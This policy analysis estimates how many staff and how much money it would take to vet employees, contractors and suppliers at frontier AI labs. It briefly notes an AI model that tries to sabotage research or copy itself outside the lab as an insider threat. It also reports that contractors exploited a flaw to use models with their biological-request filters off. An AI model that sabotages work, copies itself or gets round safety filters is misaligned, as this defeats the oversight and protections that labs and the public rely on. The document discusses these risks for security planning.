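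The amount of this work depends on how many people are already approved, so it continues even if no one new applies. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that every 100 enrolled people produce 1.13 new alerts requiring action each quarter. At that rate, 1,000 approved lab employees would produce about 11 a quarter, or 45 a year.

Continuous vetting alerts can also delay people who already hold a clearance. ClearanceJobs reports that about 984,000 contractor employees are enrolled in continuous vetting, and that their companies told DCSA they had no reliable timeline for resolving an alert. An employee with an unresolved alert may keep working but be unable to move to a new contract or programme. A lab could face the same problem when it tries to move an approved engineer to a more sensitive project.

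### How reliable the waiting times are

GAO checked 305 clearance statistics that seven agencies reported for April to June 2024 and found 63 per cent of them inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 42 statistics on waiting times, 36 were wrong, 30 of them because of a single mistake by DCSA.

Agencies were supposed to remove the 10 per cent of cases with the longest end-to-end times and calculate every average from the rest. DCSA instead removed the slowest 10 per cent separately for each stage, which made each stage look faster than it was. Suppose nine of ten applicants spend 40 days in adjudication and one spends 140, but a different applicant has the longest total wait because of a slow investigation. The correct method removes the applicant with the longest total wait and keeps the 140-day adjudication, so the adjudication average is 51 days. DCSA's method removes the 140-day case from that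 average and reports 40 days.

GAO cites the General Services Administration, whose reported initiation time was 28 days when it should have been 36. The error affected the figures for 95 per cent of clearances across government from 2020 to 2024. It also led overseers to conclude wrongly that the Pentagon had met a timeliness goal for contractors.

The official definition of initiation also left out the 3 to 10 days that applicants typically took to fill in the form, and a further 2 to 5 days if they had to correct it, because it counted time only from submission. Officials planned to include this time from fiscal 2026. It is unclear whether DCSA's initiation averages of 20 and 21 days for contractors include it. If they do not, an applicant could wait up to 15 days longer than the table shows.

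Applications sent back for correction add little to the average clearance time. From April to June 2026, investigators sent back 2.9 per cent of applications, and each took an average of 12.5 days to fix. Spread over all applicants, that is less than half a day each.

GAO's error rates do not apply directly to the 2026 figures. Its seven agencies were not a representative sample, and DCSA says it corrected its method for data from fiscal 2025 onwards. The new averages also include every case, which avoids the old mistake. But GAO found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees clearances, still had no adequate process for checking the data agencies send.

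Recent figures have changed considerably after publication. In July 2026 Jones reported that DCSA's fastest 90 per cent of top secret investigations took an average of 57 days in January to March. The next report from the Performance Accountability Council puts the same average at 90 days. The figure for April to June was 67 days, so the revision turns an apparent slowdown between the two quarters into a speed-up.

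### The delayed case-management system

DCSA still relies on old computer systems to manage this work. The Pentagon began building a replacement, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), in 2016 and expected to finish it in 2019. After repeated delays, DCSA paused development in 2024 and switched from building an entirely new system to modernising the old ones. It now aims to finish by the end of fiscal 2027.

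The Pentagon had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the old systems by the end of fiscal 2024, and it expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. GAO considers the new cost estimate reliable, but it does not consider the schedule reliable. According to Czyz, DCSA had not worked out which delayed tasks would hold up the whole project, and officials had postponed at least 46 per cent of the related milestones since April 2025.

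The delay particularly affects adjudication, because officials want NBIS to approve simple cases automatically so adjudicators can focus on difficult ones. An early version, eVetting, already does this for some agencies. In 2025 it made more than 102,000 favourable decisions and saved an estimated 4.2 million days of waiting, or about 41 days per case. By June 2026, 39 of a planned 68 agencies were using it. An AI researcher with many foreign contacts would be less likely to qualify for automatic approval.

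### Clearing outside AI specialists quickly

In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) examined how the government could bring in outside AI specialists within days or weeks during a crisis, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights. It interviewed people in government, companies, universities and non-profits, and concluded that existing clearance procedures were too slow.

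According to the study, a secret clearance takes several months on average. A top secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information, which is classified material that requires a further approval, takes at least six months and often closer to a year or more. The contractor average of 243 days, about eight months, is within that range. LawAI attributes much of the delay to investigators' interviews with applicants, relatives, friends, colleagues and neighbours.

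The researchers also found that agencies differ on past drug use. Some tolerate almost none, while others may disregard use from several years ago. Agencies can sometimes make exceptions for people whose skills they need, but without consistent standards. LawAI warns that the rules may exclude or discourage applicants, especially in Silicon Valley, where it considers drug use more common. The study gives no figures for how many AI specialists this affects.

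To reduce the delay, LawAI mainly recommends clearing specialists before a crisis and keeping them on call while they continue in their normal jobs. It also recommends money for more investigators and a reserve corps of experts who have already passed the checks. Advance clearance is limited for private companies, however, because contractors may request clearances only for the minimum number of employees they need. Jones points out that federal rules forbid them to build up "a cache of cleared employees". A contractor's employee who has no access to classified information for more than 24 months needs a new clearance.

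A vetting mandate for AI labs would make advance clearance even harder, because most of the people it covered would apply at once. LawAI had in mind a pool of specialists whom the government could select and clear over time.

### Prices and who pays

DCSA charges a fixed price for each type of investigation. The table shows the rates for first-time investigations from 1 October 2026. DCSA had expected to raise them by 10 per cent but kept them at the previous year's level (DCSA, 2025). Agencies outside the Pentagon usually buy only the investigation and adjudicate the case themselves, whereas the Pentagon's price includes adjudication.

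| Tier | Typical use | Investigation only | With adjudication (Pentagon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-risk jobs | $197 | $338 |
| 2 | Moderate-risk public trust jobs | $455 | $735 |
| 3 | Secret clearance | $455 | $735 |
| 4 | High-risk public trust jobs | $4,460 | $4,810 |
| 5 | Top secret clearance | $5,890 | $6,240 |

Public trust jobs are those in which a dishonest employee could do serious damage without seeing classified information. Some lab jobs might qualify if the government did not classify the model weights.

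With adjudication, a top secret case costs more than eight times as much as a secret one, although the average wait is only about a quarter longer. A top secret case also costs 23 times the FBI's $266 for an SRA. Interviews probably explain most of the price difference between the two clearances. When agencies order items separately, DCSA charges $1,139 for an in-depth interview with the applicant and $424 for an interview with someone who knows them. The $455 secret investigation must therefore consist mostly of records checks, while the $5,890 for a top secret investigation would pay for the applicant's interview and about 11 others.

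Foreign ties can make a secret clearance much more expensive. DCSA adds $1,056 if a case needs an extra interview with the applicant, $990 if it needs enquiries abroad and $74 for a screening of foreign connections. A Pentagon case with all three would cost $2,855 instead of $735. Many AI researchers have lived or studied abroad, so clearing an average lab employee would probably cost more than the basic price.

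DCSA is also introducing a simpler three-tier system and charges early users $1,120 for a moderate-tier case with adjudication and $6,345 for a high-tier one. The moderate price is higher than the present $735 because it spreads the average cost of the extra checks over all cases. Priority service adds about 8 per cent to the price of a top secret investigation and is not available for secret ones. Continuous vetting costs $94.80 a year per person with adjudication, or $83.40 without it.

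LawAI notes that the agency that orders an investigation pays for it, even when the applicant works for a contractor. DCSA aims to recover its full costs from these charges. Federal spending law generally prevents DCSA from starting work until the ordering agency has committed the money. An agency would therefore need a budget for vetting AI lab staff before DCSA could accept the first case, unless Congress made the labs pay.

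### Investigators and adjudicators

Czyz says DCSA carries out around 2 million background investigations a year, about 95 per cent of the government's total. None of the sources used here (her testimony, the council's reports and the price list) gives the number of investigators. The prices allow a rough estimate of the labour required, assuming, as for BRAG, that an employee costs $100,000 to $150,000 a year.

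- **Top secret investigations:** At $5,890 each, 17 to 25 investigations would cover one employee's annual cost. At BRAG's rate of 55 to 70 cases a month, an employee finishes 660 to 840 SRAs a year.
- **Total staff:** In July to September 2025, agencies counted 33,989 high-risk and 105,438 moderate-risk cases. At $5,890 and $455 each, investigating them would cost about $248 million a quarter, or $1 billion a year. That would pay for 6,600 to 9,900 people.

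Both estimates assume that the whole price pays for staff, but some of it pays for travel, computer systems and other agencies' records. The total leaves out lower-risk checks and continuous vetting, and includes some cases that other agencies investigate themselves. The total shows only that investigating these cases takes thousands of people.

Adjudication needs far less labour than investigation. The Pentagon pays $350 more for a top secret case with adjudication than another agency pays for the investigation alone. If an employee works 1,800 hours a year, $350 pays for four to six hours of their time. A case that spends 126 days in adjudication must therefore spend nearly all of that time waiting, either for an adjudicator or for more information. If the main cause is a shortage of adjudicators, hiring more would be a relatively cheap way to shorten the wait.

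## How many people at AI labs and their suppliers would need vetting

A vetting mandate could cover 2,000 people or more than 50,000, depending on which kinds of access it included. Some labs' headcounts are public, but no lab seems to have published the number of people who can access its model weights. Any total therefore combines a few reported figures with assumptions.

### Three kinds of access

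People who work for a lab differ in what they could steal or damage.

| Kind of access | What the person can do | Typical roles |
|---|---|---|
| Weight access | Copy the raw weights or disable a model's safeguards | Engineers who run training and model servers, storage administrators |
| Research access | Use unreleased models, read training code or run tests for dangerous capabilities | Researchers, most software engineers, evaluators |
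| General access | Enter the building or use an ordinary company account | Sales, finance, legal and office staff |

These groups follow the graduated checks that Just Security recommends. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI labs and government, has drafted a more detailed scheme to protect models against the most capable foreign intelligence services. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would assign every position in a company to one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at the lowest to custodians of the weights at the highest. People at the third level would have to report foreign contacts, those at the fourth would also have to give notice of travel, and custodians would accept restrictions on their work after they leave. The top two levels roughly match weight access, the third research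 access and the bottom two general access.

The two proposals differ most over employees with general access. The Just Security proposal would check them only against immigration records and watch lists. Thiergart and colleagues would have everyone fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the security clearance questionnaire, and would add interviews at the top two levels. Companies would do this vetting, but Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private checks are good enough or the government must help. If the government took over the whole scheme, a lab's accountants and engineers would wait in the same queue for vetting.

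The line between weight access and research access depends on how a lab builds its systems. The draft standard would keep the weights in isolated enclaves that run only tested and signed code and allow no interactive programming. A researcher could then run an experiment on a model without being able to copy it. At a lab without these controls, many researchers might count as having weight access.

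Vetting only staff with access to model weights would miss much of what a foreign rival wants. According to RAND, knowledge of how to train a model exists in code, documents and people's heads, and it can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. OpenAI keeps most of its code in a single shared repository. The company told Reuters, in a report published by NDTV, that the repository does not contain its model weights and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separately under strict controls. A thief who copied the shared code would therefore not get a working model, but might learn much about how to build one.

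Even an ordinary employee account can be useful to a spy. According to a court filing, the OpenAI engineer arrested in October used an AI tool for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

A count of people also leaves out AI agents. According to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself outside the lab as a separate insider threat, and background checks on employees do not address it.

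### Cloud providers, contractors and evaluators

Labs run many of their models on hardware that other companies own. Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion with Google's cloud business, $110 billion with Amazon's and $31 billion with Microsoft's, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a newsletter commentary on the company's prospectus for going public. It will also rent up to $86 billion worth of Nvidia chips from two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda. Anthropic must load a model's weights onto rented chips to run it there, so people at all five companies may be able to reach its weights.

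Encryption can keep some cloud administrators from reading the files, but Thiergart and colleagues find gaps in the protection current AI chips offer. Chip makers also design that protection without considering physical attacks. A technician who replaces server parts might therefore need vetting as much as an engineer with a password.

The number of technicians and guards who would need vetting would depend on whether the law let unvetted people work under escort. A law that used the select agent wording, "the ability to gain possession", could cover a guard with a key to the server room. Thiergart and colleagues would instead let vendors into the most protected areas if a person with the highest approval stayed with them throughout and the company logged what the vendors did.

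Escorts reduce the number of suppliers' staff who need vetting, but escorting also takes staff. The draft standard also requires two approved people to be present in these areas at all times. Covering two posts around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week (2 × 168), or at least nine people who each work 40 hours. Holidays and sickness would raise that number. A lab that used 20 such sites would need at least 180 approved people just to meet this rule.

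Data-labeling contractors, who write or grade a model's answers for use in training, could be the largest outside group. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few of them had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One of the models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, which ran for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Nobody took any model weights, but the contractors had gained a kind of access that would call for closer vetting of an employee.

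Completing the 133 million chats in the article's title within a year would take about 5,500 contractors, if each completed 100 chats a day for 240 days. The daily rate is a guess, and the chats may have taken more or less than a year, so the true number of contractors could be several times higher or lower.

Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, are probably a much smaller group. Anthropic will also host evaluators inside the company, according to thezvi. They would need at least research access.

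Adding each company's figures together would count some people twice. Google develops its own frontier models and also supplies Anthropic, so one Google administrator might be able to access both labs' model weights. That person would appear on two companies' lists but might need only one check.

### Headcounts, growth and turnover

Only two of the five labs have a usable headcount.

| Lab | Headcount | Recent growth |
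|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 5,300 on 30 September 2026 | More than fivefold in 21 months |
| OpenAI | 4,500 in March 2026 | Planned 78 per cent rise, to 8,000, by the end of 2026 |
| xAI | No separate figure; its owner, SpaceX, has about 22,000 | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind | No separate figure | Unknown |
| Meta's AI teams | No separate figure | Unknown |

Anthropic's figures come from its share prospectus, so they are the most reliable. OpenAI's figures come from two unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. It is unclear how close OpenAI has come to 8,000 employees.

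*Mỹ*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong that draws on CNN, gives SpaceX's total workforce. That total is a poor guide to the size of xAI's staff, because most SpaceX employees work on rockets and satellites. Google's and Meta's total workforces would be misleading for the same reason.

Fivefold growth in 21 months is about 150 per cent a year (5 to the power of 12/21 is 2.5). However, the number of people with sensitive access may grow more slowly than the company. Technical departments fell from 61 to 56 per cent of Anthropic's staff in a year, according to The Geek's *ИИ меняет рынок труда*, a Russian article about an internal Anthropic report. If total staff grew by 150 per cent in that year, technical staff grew by about 130 per cent. Anthropic also says that employees can use AI agents for work that would once have needed larger teams. This might slow its hiring, but has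 not done so yet.

There is almost no evidence on turnover. Andrew Benson, whose company Hill.com tracks shares in private firms, told CNN that very few people leave Anthropic, and attributed this to how much they would give up. Tiền Phong, a Vietnamese newspaper that reported his comments, gives no rate. Turnover could rise, because employees who can sell their shares have less reason to stay. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and about 96 per cent of its staff hold more than $1 million worth.

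### Scenarios of 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 people

Three totals cover most of the plausible range. Each includes everyone in the one before it.

| People covered | Who they are | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | People with weight access at the five labs and their cloud providers | Weak |
| 10,000 | The 2,000, plus lab staff and outside evaluators with research access | Fair for Anthropic and OpenAI, weak for the others |
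| 50,000 | The 10,000, plus everyone else with a badge or account at the labs, data-labelling contractors, data-centre staff and guards | Weak |

The figure of 2,000 assumes that 300 people at each of the five labs and 500 at cloud providers would need vetting. At Anthropic, 300 people would be about 6 per cent of all staff, or one in ten of those in technical departments. The total would be 1,000 if each lab had only 100 people to vet, and 3,500 if each had 600.

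Anthropic's technical departments give a starting point for the figure of 10,000. They make up 56 per cent of 5,300 people, or about 3,000. The same share at OpenAI would be about 2,500 people at its March headcount and 4,500 if it reached its target. Together, the two labs would have 5,500 to 7,500 people with research access, leaving 2,500 to 4,500 of the 10,000 for the other three labs, the cloud providers and the evaluators. Google DeepMind alone might account for that remainder, so 10,000 is more likely to be too low than too high.

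Working in a technical department is only a rough indicator of research access. Some members may never use an unreleased model, while non-technical employees at Anthropic now build software with AI coding tools, according to The Geek. The estimate also leaves out data-labelling contractors, some of whom use models in ways that could justify counting them. Adding 5,500 of them would raise the total to 15,500.

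The figure of 50,000 has the least evidence behind it. Anthropic and OpenAI would account for at most 13,300 people. If the other three labs have 5,000 each, they add 15,000, and the rough estimate for data-labelling contractors adds 5,500. That makes 33,800, so the other 16,200 would have to be cloud administrators, technicians, guards and other suppliers' staff. A law that covered all of Google, Meta and SpaceX, rather than just their AI teams, would take the total far above 50,000.

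### New cases each year

People who already work at the labs would all apply when a mandate began. After that, new cases would come from growth and from replacing people who leave:

new cases a year = people covered × (growth rate + leaving rate)

Suppose a mandate covers 10,000 people, and each year their number grows by 50 per cent and 15 per cent leave. In the first year, the labs and their suppliers would fill 5,000 new posts and replace 1,500 people, adding 6,500 cases to the original 10,000 for a total of 16,500. The 6,500 new cases alone would be more than twice the 3,007 assessments the FBI received for select agents (regulated pathogens and toxins) in fiscal 2023.

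Both rates are assumptions. A growth rate of 50 per cent is well below the rates Anthropic has recorded and OpenAI has planned, but those rates are for whole companies and may not last. The next table keeps the leaving rate at 15 per cent, varies the growth rate, and leaves out the first wave of existing staff.

| People covered at the start of the year | No growth | 50% growth | 150% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
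| 2,000 | 300 | 1,300 | 3,300 |
| 10,000 | 1,500 | 6,500 | 16,500 |
| 50,000 | 7,500 | 32,500 | 82,500 |

The 150 per cent column is hard to believe for 50,000 people, because every lab and supplier would have to grow as fast as Anthropic. The leaving rate matters less than the growth rate. For 10,000 people, lowering it from 15 to 5 per cent would remove 1,000 cases a year, and raising it to 25 per cent would add 1,000. But turnover might be much higher among guards and short-term contractors. If half of the 50,000 people left and were replaced each year, there would be 25,000 new cases a year even without growth.

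The rates should be those of the group that needs vetting rather than the whole company, because an engineer who moves from general to research access adds a case without being a new hire. A mandate could also avoid some repeat checks by letting approved researchers change labs without a new one, just as people who handle select agents at two organisations need only one SRA. If 500 of the 1,500 people who left each year joined another covered lab, the 6,500 new cases would fall to 6,000.

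Renewals would begin in the third year if approval lasted three years, as an SRA can. The table below follows the 10,000 people and assumes, for simplicity, that all of them are approved on the first day.

| Year | People at the start | First wave | Growth and replacement | Renewals | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 6,500 | 0 | 16,500 |
| 2 | 15,000 | 0 | 9,750 | 0 | 9,750 |
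| 3 | 22,500 | 0 | 14,625 | 6,141 | 20,766 |

The renewals are for first-wave staff still in their jobs after three years (10,000 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). They would apply near the end of the third year, before their approvals expired. A vetting unit that hired staff for the first wave would therefore have less to do in the second year and its heaviest workload in the third. If the covered group grew by 50 per cent a year, it would more than triple by the end of the third year. Growth that fast is more plausible for research access than for weight access.

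Renewing approvals more often would add much more work. Thiergart and colleagues propose rescreening people every 18 months at the lowest sensitivity level and every 13 months at the highest. If 10,000 people all stay in their jobs, a three-year term means about 3,300 renewals a year. An 18-month term doubles that to about 6,700, and a 13-month term raises it to about 9,200.

### Foreign nationals and who can apply

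The share of lab employees who are foreign nationals is not public. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's 2023 figure of roughly 70 per cent for leading researchers includes people born or educated abroad, whatever their citizenship, so it is best read as an upper limit. Foreign nationals probably make up a smaller share of sales staff, guards and technicians than of leading researchers.

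Thirty-eight per cent of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences such as NeurIPS 2024 took their first degrees in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier, according to figures from MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker cited by Just Security. These conferences attract researchers from around the world, and a Chinese degree does not prove Chinese citizenship. Still, the figures suggest that a rule excluding Chinese nationals would affect many of the people US labs want to hire.

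Eligibility for a clearance depends on citizenship, whereas eligibility for an SRA depends mainly on lawful presence and a clean record.

| Applicant | Security clearance | SRA |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen, including a naturalised one | Can apply; foreign ties may count against approval | Can apply |
| US permanent resident | Generally ineligible | Can apply |
| Visa holder in the United States | Generally ineligible | Can apply, unless a citizen of a country designated as a sponsor of terrorism |
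| Foreign national abroad | Generally ineligible | Cannot apply before arriving with a valid immigration status |

The nationality rule for SRAs would produce odd results at an AI lab. It would rule out an Iranian researcher on a work visa, because the State Department designates Iran as a sponsor of terrorism, but would normally allow a Chinese colleague with the same visa to be approved.

Requiring clearances would at first shorten the queue, because foreign nationals could not apply. Suppose 40 per cent of the 2,000 people with weight access are foreign nationals, a share chosen only for illustration. Only 1,200 people would then apply. If the labs replaced the other 800 with US citizens, the queue would return to 2,000, and the labs would also have to find 800 qualified people. Foreign staff could become citizens, but permanent residents usually have to wait five years before applying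 for citizenship.

The SRA route would let most of the 800 keep their jobs, but it checks much less. Just Security suggests a middle course based on export rules for military technology, which do not treat nationality alone as a reason to refuse access. Under one such rule, companies can screen a foreign employee for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with their governments' agents. A similar check could cover people who cannot hold a clearance. It would take longer than a records search because somebody has to ask about contacts and judge the answers.

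Even after a foreign employee passed vetting, the lab would still need an export licence for some jobs, and would have to keep the employee away from that work while the application was pending. US policy is to deny licences that would give Chinese nationals access to military technical data. According to Just Security, labs may have to exclude Chinese nationals from some tests, such as those designed to produce information about weapons.

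Neither route suits employees abroad well. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Anthropic planned in 2025 to triple its international workforce, with more than 100 new posts in Dublin, London and Zurich and a first Asian office in Tokyo, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). A Swiss engineer in Zurich could not get an SRA without first moving to the United States. The military export rule is a possible model for these employees too, since it can accept a clearance from the government of the country where the employer operates, even if that is not the employee's own country. US officials would then have to decide which governments' vetting to trust, and a British or Swiss agency would have to take on the cases.

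## How many staff and how much money the vetting would take

If Congress gave the FBI six months to run an SRA-type records check on 10,000 people at AI labs and their suppliers, the FBI would have to finish 1,667 cases a month. In November 2003, BRAG expected its new team to finish 56 cases a month per employee, or 71 per specialist. At that pace, the job would take 24 to 30 people. Investigating the same 10,000 people for top secret clearances would take roughly 800 to 1,200 people in the same time.

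### Staff for a records check

The calculation needs three inputs:

staff = people to check ÷ (months allowed × cases per employee per month)

With six months allowed, and rounding up to whole people, it gives these results.

| People covered | Cases a month | Staff at 71 cases each | Staff at 56 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 333 | 5 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 1,667 | 24 | 30 |
| 50,000 | 8,333 | 118 | 149 |

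The rate of 71 leaves out managers, so a unit with 24 specialists would also need a few supervisors. Allowing a year instead of six months would halve the number of staff needed.

The table covers only people who already have the jobs. In the 10,000 scenario, if the labs and their suppliers grew by 50 per cent a year and replaced the 15 per cent of staff who left each year, another 3,250 people would apply during the six months. The unit would then need 32 to 40 staff.

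BRAG could not take on this work at its present size. The regulators granted about 351 approvals a month in 2024, and at that rate 10,000 people would take 28 months even if BRAG stopped all its other work. BRAG could probably work faster if more people applied. But even if today's team could finish 500 cases a month, as the 2003 team expected to, 351 select agent cases would leave room for only 149 others, and the 10,000 would take about 67 months. If there were only 251 select agent cases a month, the FBI's count for fiscal 2023, the 10,000 would take 40 months.

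Refusals and appeals would add little work. BRAG found 18 restricted persons in 2024, seven of them in the country unlawfully, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. That was one for every 234 approvals. By the end of 2004, BRAG had restricted 72 people and cleared 11,830, or one restriction for every 164 clearances. Those rates imply 43 to 61 refusals among 10,000 AI workers. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General reported that 20 of the 72 people appealed and that BRAG reversed 6 of those decisions. At the same rate, a new unit might expect 12 to 17 appeals.

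### If 10,000 people apply within three months

A team that can finish the work in six months may still build up a long queue, because applications don't arrive at an even rate. In 2003, about 70 per cent of the applications that BRAG received before the November deadline had arrived by the end of July.

BRAG claimed that its 18 temporary staff could finish 1,200 cases a month. If 10,000 people applied at an even rate over three months, a unit with that capacity would finish 3,600 cases in that time and have 6,400 left. If it took cases in order of arrival, the last applicant would wait about 5.3 months (6,400 ÷ 1,200).

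New hires then start to apply. The 10,000 scenario has 6,500 new cases a year, or 542 a month, so the queue shrinks by only 658 a month (1,200 − 542). Clearing the queue of 6,400 cases takes 9.7 months (6,400 ÷ 658).

| Months after the start | Open cases | Wait for someone who applies then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,133 | 1.8 months |
| 2 | 4,267 | 3.6 months |
| 3 | 6,400 | 5.3 months |
| 6 | 4,426 | 3.7 months |
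| 9 | 2,452 | 2.0 months |
| 12 | 478 | 0.4 months |

An engineer hired six months after the start would wait almost four months, even though the rush had ended three months before they were hired. For simplicity, the table leaves out people hired in the first three months. Including them would raise the peak to about 8,000 cases.

To keep the longest wait to 45 days, BRAG's target, the unit would have to finish all 10,000 cases within 4.5 months of the start. That is 2,222 cases a month, which would require 32 to 40 staff. Afterwards, 542 new cases a month would require only 8 to 10.

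The unit would need 25 to 31 people again in the third year if approvals lasted three years and the workforce kept growing by 50 per cent a year. That year would bring about 20,800 cases, including the first renewals. If the unit had borrowed staff for the initial rush and sent them back, as the FBI did in 2003, many of the third-year staff would be new to the work.

### Incomplete forms, outside checks and untrained analysts

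Each row below changes one assumption in the surge calculation and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Cases finished a month | Left after three months | Last applicant's wait | Time to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 6,400 | 5.3 months | 9.7 months |
| 41% of files are incomplete and take half as much work again | 996 | 7,012 | 7.0 months | 15.4 months |
| 40% of applicants need outside checks and take twice the work | 857 | 7,429 | 8.7 months | 23.6 months |
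| Analysts work at half speed for the first three months | 600, then 1,200 | 8,200 | 6.8 months | 12.5 months |

The share of incomplete files comes from BRAG's experience in 2003, but the extra work per file is a guess. BRAG's claim of 1,200 cases a month may already allow for some of that work. At the end of 2004 only 13 per cent of open cases were incomplete, and at that share the last applicant would wait 5.9 months.

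Outside checks would probably matter more at an AI lab than at most employers, because many of its staff were born abroad. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which vets port workers, airport workers and drivers of hazardous cargo, sends every applicant born outside the United States to a human reviewer, according to GAO's *Transportation Security*. The 40 per cent figure in the table is only an illustration.

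These checks can also take up to six months, in BRAG's experience, however many staff the unit hires. If the analyst requests outside records only on opening the file, the last applicant could wait 5.3 months in the queue and another 6 for the records, more than 11 months in total. Requesting the records as soon as the form arrives would let the two waits overlap and cut the total to about 6 months.

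TSA's experience supports the assumption about untrained staff. After TSA opened its Adjudication Center in 2005, it used three contractors, and each change caused delays while new people learned the job. Trainees needed a second review to approve a case until they met targets for output and accuracy. Too few met them, so federal employees had to take over part of the work. BRAG had a worse start than assumed in the table, finishing almost nothing in its first seven weeks.

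A modest loss of output makes the queue take disproportionately longer to clear, because only the capacity left over after new cases reduces it. If output fell by 29 per cent, from 1,200 cases a month to 857, the monthly reduction in the queue would fall by more than half, from 658 to 315. With all three problems at once, the unit would eventually finish 748 cases a month, and the last applicant would wait almost a year. If the workforce kept growing by 50 per cent, new cases would rise to 812 a month in the second year, more than the unit could finish, and the queue would never clear.

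Job changes could add work that the table leaves out. The regulators had opened a new record each time someone reapplied after changing job or name, and by March 2004 BRAG had found more than 1,300 duplicates in their databases. AI researchers who move between labs would cause the same problem unless every lab used the same identifying number for each person.

### Adding lab staff to the clearance queue

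The Performance Accountability Council reported that DCSA had more than 152,000 investigations open in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. The table compares the number of staff in each scenario with that inventory, then multiplies the number of staff by DCSA's prices with adjudication, which are $6,240 for top secret and $735 for secret.

| People covered | Share of DCSA's inventory | Days of government-wide high-risk work | Cost at top secret | Cost at secret |
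|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.3% | 5 | $12.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 10,000 | 6.6% | 27 | $62.4 million | $7.4 million |
| 50,000 | 33% | 135 | $312 million | $36.8 million |

The share of inventory understates the strain top secret cases would cause, since they take much more work than most of DCSA's open cases. The middle column is a better guide. Agencies counted 33,989 high-risk cases in July to September 2025, or about 369 a day. If 10,000 lab employees joined that queue at once and DCSA hired nobody, everyone who applied after them would wait about 27 days longer. Most of those people would have nothing to do with AI, since the same investigators vet military and other government staff.

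Fifty thousand new cases would nearly repeat the increase of 54,000 that DCSA had already seen since January 2026.

DCSA's price for a top secret investigation implies that one employee completes 17 to 25 a year. Finishing 10,000 in six months would therefore take about 790 to 1,180 people, compared with 24 to 30 for the records check. The investigation estimate is rough because part of the price pays for travel and computers. Adjudication, at four to six hours a case, would need another 44 to 67 people.

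If 40 per cent of the 10,000 were foreign nationals, who generally can't hold a clearance, the government would investigate only 6,000 people at top secret level, for $37.4 million. The cost of vetting all 10,000 at secret level would rise from $7.4 million to $28.6 million if every case needed DCSA's extra interview and foreign checks.

### The yearly public budget

Costs continue after the first wave of checks because of new hires, replacements and renewals. The next table uses the 10,000 scenario, with 50 per cent growth and 15 per cent of people leaving each year. It uses the FBI's charge of $266 for a records check and includes renewals after three years. Clearances have no three-year renewal, so those rows instead include DCSA's annual charge of $94.80 for continuous vetting for each person covered at the start of the year.

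| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time cases | 16,500 | 9,750 | 14,625 |
| Renewals (records check only) | 0 | 0 | 6,141 |
| Cost of records checks | $4.4 million | $2.6 million | $5.5 million |
| Cost of secret clearances | $13.1 million | $8.6 million | $12.9 million |
| Cost of top secret clearances | $103.9 million | $62.3 million | $93.4 million |

For 2,000 people, the first year would cost about $0.9 million for records checks or $20.8 million for top secret clearances. Costs rise in proportion to the number of people, so for 50,000 they would be $22 million or $520 million. These figures assume that prices stay at their present level, and the clearance figures also assume that everyone is eligible.

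The first wave would cost $14.6 million if the 2,000 people with access to the weights had top secret investigations and the other 8,000 had records checks. Top secret investigations for all 10,000 would cost $62.4 million.

These budgets assume that the government uses databases and offices it already has. The $266 excludes the cost of the regulators who make the final decision on access to select agents, and an AI scheme would need someone in that role. It would also need inspectors to check that labs admitted only approved people. A new computer system could cost more than all the vetting. In 2013 TSA expected to spend $631 million by 2025 on a system to manage its vetting programmes, although that system was for millions of people.

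### A test against the port workers' credential

The Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC) shows how a records check works on a much larger scale. This biometric card lets maritime workers enter secure areas of ports and ships without an escort. About 2.3 million people held one in December 2025, according to GAO's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2026), 46 times as many as in the largest AI scenario.

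Most applicants go to one of about 530 enrolment centres, which a contractor runs for TSA. They bring identity documents and give fingerprints. Computers compare their details with terrorist watch lists, immigration records and criminal records. If a US-born applicant has no matches, the system can approve the application without human review. The other applications go to the Adjudication Center, where contractors may approve a case but only federal employees may refuse one.

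The approval normally lasts five years, with automated monitoring throughout. Some crimes, such as murder and terrorism offences, bar an applicant permanently. Others, such as arson, count only if the applicant was convicted within the past seven years or released from prison within the past five. The SRA is stricter about crime, since a conviction for any crime punishable by more than a year in prison counts. It also covers classified FBI case files.

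A new card costs the applicant $124, and an online renewal costs $116. In its 2024 fee review, TSA put the programme's cost at $315 million over five years and divided it by 2,659,000 transactions, which include renewals and replacement cards. That comes to $118 per transaction, less than half the FBI's price for an SRA. Fees covered 99 per cent of TSA's costs between fiscal 2019 and 2023, so the programme needs almost no tax money.

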